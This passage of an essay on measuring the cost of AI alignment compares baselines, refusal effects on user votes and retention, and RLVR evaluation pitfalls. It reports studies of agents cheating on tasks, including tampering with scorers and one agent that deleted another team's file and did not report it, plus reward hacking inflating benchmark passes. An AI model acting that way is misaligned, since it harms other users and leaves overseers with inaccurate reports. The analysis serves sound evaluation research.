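| 85 | 15 | 70 | −1 |

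The competitor may be a weaker company that does no alignment work or a stronger one that gives up more for alignment than the developer does. The two published scores would be the same either way, so readers can't tell from them which is true.

Market share is even harder to interpret, because price, interface and reputation affect it too. Kireyev (2026) makes this point in *RAW* about companies that build products on other firms' models. If such a company changed providers to learn how much refusals hurt its business, the model's capability, style, speed and price would change too.

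Leike's assumption of a level playing field would remove most of the difference in P, but the two taxes would still differ.

### Taxes that every developer pays

If two developers have equal resources and the same alignment tax, their products will score the same, however large the tax is. Suppose both could have scored 82 without the tax but score 71 with it. If the tax doubled to 22 points, both would score 60. Comparing the two products would still show no tax, even though every customer would have a worse product.

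Zero is the correct answer for a company worried about losing customers to its competitor, but it is badly wrong as a measure of alignment's burden on society. Leike notes that alignment taxes discourage alignment work even without competition, because customers pay less for a less capable model and each day of delay loses revenue. Some customers may also stop using AI for a task altogether, and a comparison between rival products doesn't count that loss.

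Regulators can create a shared tax on purpose. In Leike's view, companies in a highly competitive market can't take on large alignment taxes unless someone enforces the same standards on all of them. A common rule removes the advantage a company would otherwise get from doing the least alignment work.

The same rule needn't affect every company equally. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) uses votes from LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two models, to estimate how refusals affect which models people choose and whether they make risky requests. Proprietary models gave better answers but refused more often, which allowed weaker open models to compete for the risky requests. In the paper's model of the market, a uniform moderation policy could make the proprietary models more dominant. Kireyev and Vitorino predicted this from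 the votes and didn't observe a market before and after such a policy.

### Capability and cheating in late 2026

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single capability index. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), it reported that the two models were roughly tied. The security company Gray Swan measured how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which is closer to a measure of alignment.

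*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent that was asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

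According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the same results, gives 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

These figures show that a model can be among the most capable on sale and still rarely cheat. So a developer can keep cheating low without falling behind its public rivals.

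Tied capability scores don't show that a company can keep its model's cheating rate low without losing capability. OpenAI and Anthropic may each have given up several points of capability to train their models not to cheat, and if both gave up the same amount, their models would still be tied. OpenAI may also have given up more than Anthropic to get its lower cheating rate, then made up the difference with more computation or better data.

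The difference between the two leaders is also small for a test of this size. The published rate is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that cheated in about four-fifths of its runs on one scenario and never on the others would score 3.3%, which is the whole difference between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Grok 4.7's rate is far too high to come from one scenario.

A second GPT-6.2 Astra, trained in the same way but without the work against cheating, would be a much better unaligned baseline than Grok 4.7, even though Grok 4.7 cheats a lot. If Grok 4.7 scored below GPT-6.2 Astra on a capability test, the comparison would show an alignment bonus, and if it scored above, a tax. Either result could come entirely from differences in what the two companies spent on their models. However, only OpenAI could build the second Astra.

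Avoiding cheating may also help a product sell. The team that lost its file would presumably pay for a more careful agent. If customers value this enough, a developer could gain business even if a performance tax lowers its benchmark score.

### Correlations across many models

Comparing more products doesn't solve the problem. Researchers often plot a safety score against a capability score for a dozen or more models, but the slope of the line doesn't show whether there is an alignment tax.

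*HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 400 requests for advice from people whose options are limited, for example because they are stateless. An AI judge scored each answer from 1 to 5 on whether the person could act on it (which the researchers call capability) and on how safe it would be to follow. The correlation between the two scores, calculated from the published averages, is about 0.92, or about 0.65 without the four weakest models.

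The pattern can disappear among models from the same company. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on safety. Iranmanesh and colleagues conclude that stronger models aren't consistently safer. This is a fair reading of the results for the better models, but it is easy to miss in the full set.

Even a perfect correlation between safety and capability wouldn't identify a tax, because a tax depends on what the same developer would have achieved with less alignment work. Suppose three companies could score 60, 80 and 100 points by ignoring alignment. Alignment work lowers their scores by 2, 6 and 10 points, to 58, 74 and 90, and the models that lose more points are safer. The safest model is then also the most capable, and the correlation is strongly positive even though alignment work lowered every score. This happens because the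 richest company can afford more work on both capability and alignment.

A negative correlation can mislead too, particularly when safety is measured by whether models cheat. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks and checked how they had passed. Excluding cheated passes lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%, and cheating had inflated some models' scores as much as fivefold. A model that doesn't cheat will look less capable on such a test even if the training that made it honest didn't reduce its abilities. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) describes the wider evidence on capability and cheating as mixed.

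Comparing only public products adds another bias. Developers sometimes withhold a capable model because it fails safety tests, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Leaving out such models makes capability and safety look more compatible than they are.

Researchers can adjust for some differences between companies, such as estimated training computation. They would still have to assume that the remaining differences, including data quality and talent, are unrelated to how much alignment work each company does. That assumption is hard to believe, and companies publish too little about these differences or their alignment work for outsiders to check it.

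### How refusals affect people's votes

Users' reactions to refusals, one visible effect of safety work, are easier to measure. Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, collected suitable data. As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains, a visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two models chosen by the site, and votes before learning the models' names, so their reputations can't affect the vote.

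*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 of these contests, each with one prompt and two answers. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand and trained a classifier on them to sort the rest. The classifier separated refusals on ethical grounds from technical ones, such as when a model has no access to current prices, and agreed with the hand labels on 88% of the answers held back for testing.

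| Type of answer | Number | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87,054 | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 8% | 51% | 41% |

An ethical refusal won 8% of the time overall but only 4% against a normal answer, so it must have done better when the other model also refused or added a disclaimer. This is the shared tax on a small scale, because a refusal loses fewer votes when the competing response is also restricted.

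Before any adjustment, ethical refusals won 28 percentage points less often than normal answers. After Pasch adjusted for the two models, the other answer's type, and the length and relevance of both answers, an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 37.5 points. The gap may have grown because better models refused more often, as Kireyev and Vitorino found. Those models' other answers won votes, which would have hidden part of the penalty in the unadjusted comparison.

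Ethical refusals were about 2.7% of all answers, so a 37.5-point penalty on them lowers a model's overall win rate by only about one point. At the same penalty, a model that refused 10% of requests would lose nearly four points.

Part of that loss isn't the kind of tax that matters to a regulator, because some people asked for things a model ought to refuse. An automated filter flagged 30% of the refused prompts as potentially harmful. Refusals won 11% of the contests on flagged prompts and 7% on the rest, which included jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Most of the lost votes therefore came from requests the filter did not flag, though it will have missed some harmful ones.

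The way a model refuses also matters. Longer ethical refusals did better in Pasch's data. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), an experiment with 480 people, participants reacted most negatively to flat refusals and least negatively to answers that gave general information without usable details. A developer might therefore recover some of the lost votes without having its model comply with additional harmful requests.

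An evaluator who replaces human voters with an AI judge may miss much of the penalty that people give ethical refusals. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) found that AI judges rated these refusals considerably more favourably than people did, but found no such difference for technical refusals.

Votes on an anonymous website are still very different from purchases. Voters give up nothing by choosing the other model, and they are probably more eager to test a model's limits than most customers are. A bank choosing a chatbot for its website might even count some of these refusals in the model's favour.

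### Whether users leave after a refusal

Kireyev's study used records of real conversations. A chatbot's output is partly random, so it may refuse one person's request and answer a nearly identical one from someone else. Kireyev compared such cases within each model, adjusting for the content and riskiness of the prompt, and checked whether each user then sent another message.

The records covered 15 models in two public collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. Thirteen combinations of model and collection had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven, a refusal lowered the chance of another message by about 3 to 17 percentage points, and in the other six the effect was indistinguishable from zero. The original GPT-4 of March 2023 had the largest drop, 17.4 points. The November 2023 and January 2024 versions had drops of 13.4 and 9.8 points.

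Simply comparing refused and answered requests would often have exaggerated the damage, because people who made risky requests were less likely to continue the conversation whatever the model did. For Koala-13b, an early open chatbot, the drop in the continuation rate was 21 points before adjustment and about 3 after.

Because this method compares each model with itself, it can detect a loss even when every competitor refuses the same requests. It also avoids the differences in price, interface and capability that confound comparisons between products. But it works poorly for the strictest models. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of risky requests, leaving too few answers for a precise comparison.

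The results also depend on who uses the model. The same version of GPT-4o lost 7.6 points after a refusal in a general sample of conversations but 2.9 in a sample with many risky requests. A company therefore can't apply a figure from another product, or even from the same model with different users, to its own customers.

Users can end a conversation and still keep using the product, and continuing isn't always a good sign. In one set of GPT-3.5 conversations, refusals seemed to make people more likely to continue, though the estimate was very uncertain. Of the follow-up messages that contained any text, 78% repeated or escalated the refused request, so the users who sent them still hadn't got what they wanted.

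### Following customers through a change

Neither Pasch nor Kireyev observed people switching products. A developer could measure switching by following its customers before and after it tightened or loosened a safeguard, and comparing those the change affected with those it didn't.

Suppose a developer introduces a stricter biology filter. The share of biologists who renew their subscriptions falls from 90% to 80%, while the share of accountants, who rarely trigger the filter, falls from 90% to 87%. The accountants' 3-point fall estimates how much the biologists' renewal rate would have fallen without the filter, for instance because of a price rise or a new rival. The filter's estimated effect is the remaining 7 points. Surveying the lost customers would show how many switched to a less restricted competitor and how many stopped using such products.

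Cancellations after a change in a model's behaviour are a good measure of its effect only if nothing else was driving customers away at the time. Claude Fable 5's return in July 2026 with a stricter classifier would make a poor test, because Anthropic had just taken the product off the market for weeks, and some customers will have left because of that. Outsiders also need to know when a model's behaviour changed, which developers don't always announce. Repeated audits like the one in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) could show when, but only the companies have records of who cancelled.

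Comparing votes before and after the filter, without an unaffected group, would be less reliable. People who judge chatbots have become more demanding over time, according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, so a product can lose votes even if its developer changes nothing. Comparing biologists with accountants corrects for this if both groups' standards rise at the same rate. It would still give the wrong answer if a competitor launched a popular biology tool in the same month as the filter.

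## Running the comparison and reporting it

Choosing a baseline settles which two systems to compare, but the measured tax also depends on how the evaluator tests them. The prompt, the number of attempts and chance can each change the size of the tax, and sometimes its sign.

Much of the best evidence on this comes from research on reasoning rather than safety, specifically on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a mechanical check supplies the reward. Researchers usually report how much the training raised the model's score. Such a gain is a negative tax, and the same mistakes can distort it.

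### Getting the best out of both systems

A badly prompted baseline scores too low, which makes the training appear to have helped more than it did. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, showed how large this error can be. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a raw model specialised in mathematics, on five sets of problems and varied only the text around each question. After they trained the model with RLVR, it averaged 51.4%.

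| Text around the question | Raw model's average (%) | Tax on the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Description of an assistant that thinks before answering | 0.0 | −51.4 |
| Four worked examples | 23.8 | −27.6 |
| Chat format with an instruction to reason step by step | 26.5 | −24.9 |
| None | 38.2 | −13.2 |

Liu and colleagues had used the chat format in training. Giving the raw model that format produces a bonus of 24.9 points, but nearly half of this disappears when the raw model gets the bare question. For a smaller version of the model, the bonus falls from 17.9 points to 9.0. (The paper prints the larger model's score on one test, AIME 2024, as 0.2 without a template. It must be 20, because the average of 38.2 works only with that figure.)

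Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers pretrained it on questions joined directly to their answers, so that any extra text made the input less familiar. Raw Llama and DeepSeek models, however, were more likely to answer when the question came in a suitable template. An evaluator therefore can't use one neutral prompt for every raw model.

In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared RLVR papers and concluded that most had understated their baselines. One of the seven, *Spurious Rewards*, reported that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its score on the MATH500 mathematics test by 21.4 points, and that rewarding correct answers raised it by 28.8. The paper gave the raw model's score as about 49%, but other researchers had measured 64.3%. With the higher baseline, the gain from random rewards shrinks to about 6 points and the gain from rewarding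 correct answers to about 14.

This correction may go too far, because it subtracts one laboratory's baseline score from another laboratory's trained-model score. If the second set-up would have raised the trained model's score too, part of the 15-point correction is wrong. Chandak and colleagues asked researchers to publish their trained weights and their models' individual answers, which would let others test both models the same way.

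The 64.3% figure comes from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025), which tested some pairs in a single set-up. Liu and colleagues' trained model scored 79.4% on MATH500, 15.1 points more than the raw version. Based on the scores Liu and colleagues published, the gain on the same test would be 29.4 points with the chat format and 11.0 with the bare question. The training did help, but by about half as much as the chat-format comparison suggests.

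Giving both models the same prompt favours whichever model was trained on it. To measure an alignment tax, the evaluator should usually find a good prompt for each model, because a developer who sold the baseline would do so too. OpenAI did something similar when it searched for a prompt that would help GPT-3 compete with InstructGPT. The evaluator should try the same number of prompts for each model, because the best of 20 will tend to beat the best of two by luck alone, and should choose between them using practice questions that aren't in the test.

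Other settings also affect scores. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, could move accuracy by up to 15 points. They recommend tuning such settings for each model and then keeping them fixed across tasks. The testing software can also affect the comparison. Two reasoning models scored 26.6% and 22.2% on AIME 2024 with one program, but 26.6% and 17.7% with another, which doubled the gap.

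Limits on answer length are especially risky when training has changed how much a model writes. In tests by Liu and colleagues, a DeepSeek reasoning model averaged 28.5% with a 3,000-token limit and 54.7% with an 8,000-token limit. It trailed the model they had trained by 23 points at the lower limit and led it by 3 points at the higher one.

A model may also have memorised the test. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 80% of each MATH500 question. It still reached the right answer 58% of the time, but never did so on the newer AIME 2025. Training that only helps a model retrieve memorised answers will look like better reasoning. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that the model trained by Liu and colleagues gained 7.3 points on AIME 2024 but only 0.1 on AIME 2025. Both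 tests are small, but the difference is a good reason to include questions newer than both models.

### Fixing the number of attempts

Models often answer the same question differently each time, so researchers also measure how many questions a model can solve in several attempts. A question counts as solved if at least one of *k* attempts is right. They call the resulting score pass@*k*. If a model has probability *p* of solving a question on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it within *k* attempts is

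1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

To estimate this, an evaluator collects *n* answers to a question, where *n* is at least *k*, and counts the *c* correct ones. The estimate is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With two correct answers out of ten, for example, the estimate for five attempts is 1 − 56/252, or 78%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this measure in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* to compare raw models with their RLVR-trained versions. The table shows how their results for Qwen2.5-7B on 821 hard mathematics problems changed during training.

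| Model | Solved in 1 attempt (%) | Tax | Solved in 256 attempts (%) | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 10.2 | | 69.1 | |
| After 150 steps | 25.1 | −14.9 | 68.3 | 0.8 |
| After 300 steps | 27.1 | −16.9 | 66.6 | 2.5 |
| After 450 steps | 28.3 | −18.1 | 63.9 | 5.2 |

The training produced a large bonus with one attempt and a tax with 256 attempts, and both kept growing. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already find, but causes it to lose some others. On AIME 2024, the raw model solved 23 of the 30 questions given enough attempts. The trained model solved 19, all of which the raw model also solved.

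Training can raise a model's one-attempt score while lowering its five-attempt score, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model can use two methods on a set of 100 questions. Method A always solves the same 70 and no others, and method B always solves only the other 30. The raw model picks a method at random on each attempt, so it solves 50% of questions in one attempt. Training makes it pick A nine times out of ten, which raises the one-attempt score to 66%. With two attempts, both models solve 75%. With five, the raw model solves 96.9% and the trained one 82.3%, because the trained model rarely uses method B.

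Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, a paper by a different Liu, proves a general version of this. It models training as a shift in how often a model uses each method:

w(j) ∝ w₀(j) exp(τ f(j)),

where w₀(j) is how often the raw model uses method j, f(j) is that method's average success rate, and τ is the amount of training. If every method is the only way to solve some of the problems, any gain in the one-attempt score must lower the chance of solving at least one problem. The raw model is then certain to overtake at many attempts if the problems it finds hardest depend entirely on below-average methods. If a good method also works on those problems, it may never overtake. The theorem can't tell an evaluator which case applies to a real model.

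Some experiments suggest that the losses do occur on hard problems. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the losses to problems the raw model rarely solves. During training, the model may settle on a wrong approach before it ever produces a right one that could be rewarded.

Several other replies dispute the conclusion that RLVR teaches nothing new. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, attribute the loss of diversity to training too long on problems the model can already solve. A model that solves a problem once in eight attempts will almost certainly solve it within 256, so more practice on that problem can't noticeably raise the 256-attempt score, but it can make the model's answers less varied. In their run, the last 15 of 20 passes through the training data raised the one-attempt score from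 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered the 256-attempt score from 75.2% to 70.6%.

When Chen and colleagues trained a model only on problems that had gone unsolved in eight attempts, the trained model's 256-attempt score on difficult tests rose above the raw model's. This is better evidence of new ability than their other finding, that ordinary training made some previously unsolved problems solvable. A problem that the model solves once in 256 attempts on average has a 37% chance of going unsolved in any given 256, so some of those problems will have seemed to become solvable only by luck.

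*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training can go beyond the raw model's limits if researchers guide the model on problems it never solves. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), concludes that the outcome depends largely on how close the raw model already is to solving the task.

The training algorithm and the range of attempts also matter. Yue and colleagues tried six algorithms, and three matched or slightly beat the raw model at 256 attempts. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) reported that RLVR raised scores over several attempts by 10 to 30 points, but when Yue and colleagues tested models from that project, the raw versions caught up with enough attempts. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested only up to ten attempts and found no consistent loss, but one of their trained models' lead over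 its starting checkpoint on AIME 2024 shrank from 9.0 points with one attempt to 0.6 with five and 0.2 with ten.

The right number of attempts for measuring an alignment tax depends on how people will use the system. Someone chatting with an assistant usually reads one answer. A programmer with automatic tests can generate a hundred solutions and keep one that passes, and an attacker looking for a dangerous answer can also keep trying. These experiments concern reasoning training, but preference training also makes a model's answers less varied, so a one-attempt comparison could miss a similar loss.

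Evaluators should choose the number of attempts before they see any results, as Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) recommend in *EvalSafetyGap* for safety tests. Tu and colleagues ask researchers to publish the whole curve of accuracy against attempts, with the same settings for both models. Readers could then see whether the tax changes sign, and at how many attempts.

### Converting the gap into computation

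A difference in points is hard to compare with a price. This is one reason to use Leike's measure from *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, which is the extra computation the aligned model needs to match the baseline. If every attempt uses the same amount of computation, the tax is the average number of attempts per task, minus one.

Generating two answers on every task is therefore a 100% tax. Generating four answers on a tenth of tasks is a 30% tax, because the average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 answers per task. Leike's figure of 40% for the second case is right only if the four answers are in addition to a first one, for example because the system tries once, fails a check and then generates four more. The average is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4.

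An evaluator can make a rough conversion from two test scores. Let the baseline solve a share *b* of tasks in one attempt and the aligned model a share *a*. The aligned model matches the baseline after *k* attempts if 1 − (1 − a)ᵏ = b, which gives

k = ln(1 − b) / ln(1 − a).

If the baseline succeeds 60% of the time and the aligned model 50%, then k = ln 0.4 / ln 0.5 ≈ 1.32, which is a tax of about 32%. By the same formula, the 10% tax that Leike thought might be prohibitive corresponds to a drop in the success rate from 60% to about 56.5%.

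A system can't make 1.32 attempts at a task, so the actual tax depends on how it uses its extra attempts. If it generates a second answer on some tasks before checking the first, each second answer raises the chance of success on that task from 50% to 75%. It then needs a second answer on 40% of tasks to reach 60% overall, which is a 40% tax. If it checks the first answer and tries again only after a failure, it needs a second attempt on 40% of the failures, or 20% of all tasks, which is a 20% tax.

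These figures assume a perfect checker. Mathematics with known answers and code with thorough tests come close to having one, but most work doesn't. If the checker picks the right answer only 80% of the time when only one of two answers is right, a second answer raises the chance of success to 65% instead of 75%. The system then needs second answers on two-thirds of tasks, a 67% tax, not counting the checker's own computation.

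The formula also assumes that all tasks are equally hard and that attempts are independent, which can be badly wrong. The raw model in the table above solved 10.2% of problems in one attempt. If all the problems had been equally hard, it would have solved practically all of them in 256 attempts, but it solved 69.1%. In the extreme case, an aligned model always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half, so more attempts can't raise its score to 60%. Measuring the aligned model's score at two, four and eight attempts to see where it reaches the baseline's is safer.

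The conversion also has to account for differences in answer length. If the aligned model's answers are 20% longer, 1.32 attempts use about 1.59 times the baseline's computation, and the tax is 59%. Refusals are better left out of the conversion, because retrying every refusal might get harmless requests answered but would also give people more chances to get a harmful answer.

### Allowing for chance

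AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each on AIME 2024 and two other tests, changing only the random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices. Scores typically varied by 5 to 15 points, and varied most on AIME 2024. They recommend at least ten runs on tests this small.

The makers of Open-RS3, a small reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning, reported a score of 46.7% on AIME 2024. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured an average of 29.7% over ten runs, compared with 28.7% for the model it was trained from. The standard error of that one-point difference (the typical size of chance error) is about 2.1 points, so the test gives no good evidence that the training helped.

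Repeating a test averages out the randomness in a model's answers, but it can't correct for an unrepresentative set of questions. For that, the evaluator needs more questions, or at least a comparison that makes better use of the existing ones. In the invented example, the helpful-only model answered 78 of 100 questions correctly and the aligned model answered 74. If the evaluator treats the two scores as independent, the 4-point difference has a standard error of about 6 points.

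Both models answered the same questions, though, and most of the luck in the choice of questions affects them equally. A paired comparison takes advantage of this by looking only at the questions on which they differed. Suppose both models were right on 70 questions, only the helpful-only model on 8, only the aligned model on 4, and neither on 18. If B and C are the two numbers of questions that only one model got right, and n is the total, the standard error of the difference is

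√(B + C − (B − C)²/n) / n.

Here the standard error is √11.84 / 100, or 3.4 points, which is well below 6 but still almost as large as the tax. (A fair coin tossed 12 times will split at least as unevenly as 8 to 4 about 39% of the time.) The 95% range runs from roughly −3 to 11 points. With 1,000 questions and the same proportions, it would run from about 2 to 6, and the evaluator could be fairly confident that the tax was real. Outsiders can make this calculation only if the developer publishes every individual answer, not just the totals.

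Adding more questions or collecting more answers will not show whether repeating the training would give the same result. In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) trained Mistral-7B with direct preference optimisation and found that changing only the seed could determine whether the model favoured the right or wrong answers on a set of three logic questions. With so few questions, the result is weak evidence about Mistral's reasoning in general, but it does show that one training run can be a poor guide to a method. At one setting, the variance between seeds on these questions was 27 times as large for Mistral as for LLaMA-2-7B.

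Pollanen compared two training schedules by running both with the same five seeds and testing the differences within each pair. An evaluator can do the same with an alignment measure by training pairs of models that share a seed and differ only in that measure. Suppose five such pairs show taxes of 1, 6, 3, 5 and 5 points. The average is 4 points, with a standard error of 0.9 and, because there are so few pairs, a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5 to 6.5. That interval accounts for random variation in training, but if all the pairs were evaluated on the same questions, it doesn't account for variation in the choice of questions.

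A researcher who recommends a training method to others has to account for variation between training runs, although someone deciding whether to buy a finished model can ignore it, because they will get that particular model. Yet a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, which Ulurmak and Kurban cite, found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

### What to report

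Unanswered questions can distort a comparison as much as Fable 5's refusals did. On a set of factual questions, Tu and colleagues found that an instruction-tuned Qwen model with 32 billion parameters gave no usable answer to 2,492, while a reasoning model of the same size left only 63 unanswered. On the questions both attempted, they were almost equally accurate, at 17.4% and 17.1%. Counting blanks as errors would reward the second model for guessing more often and penalise an aligned model that had learned to decline questions it could not answer.

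A useful report of an alignment tax needs to include:

- The exact name of the baseline and every stage of training it has had, since "base model" can mean almost anything.
- The baseline's safety score next to the aligned system's, from the same test.
- The prompts, sampling settings and length limits for both systems, and how many prompts the evaluator tried for each.
- The number of attempts, and how the evaluator chose among the answers.
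- The rule for scoring refusals and blanks, with the number of each.
- The number of questions and training runs, with a range for the tax.
- Results for at least two baselines, with all the scores, so that readers can calculate the tax that matters to them.

The last item would have prevented much of the confusion over results such as those of Huang and colleagues, where the tax from one set of safety data was positive against one reasonable baseline and negative against another. Developers will often already have the scores for both baselines.

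Readers can detect many errors from the published figures alone.

| Error | Effect on the tax | How to spot it |
|---|---|---|
| Poor prompt for the baseline | Too low, or a false bonus | The same model scores much higher elsewhere, or improves with a few examples |
| Length limit too short | Too high if the aligned model writes more, too low if the baseline does | Many answers stop exactly at the limit |
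| More attempts for one system | Favours that system | One score is for a single attempt and the other for the best of several |
| Baseline already safety-trained | Omits the earlier loss or gain | The model's name includes "Instruct", or it refuses many harmful requests |
| Baseline safer than the "aligned" system | Not an alignment tax at all | The baseline gives fewer harmful answers |
| Blanks or refusals counted as errors | Too high if the aligned model declines more often | The gap shrinks on questions that both systems answered |
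| Baseline score copied from another paper | Could be wrong in either direction | The report gives no test settings for the baseline |
| Memorised test questions | Could be wrong in either direction | The difference disappears on newer questions |
| Too few questions or runs | Could have the wrong sign | The tax amounts to only a few questions, with no range given |
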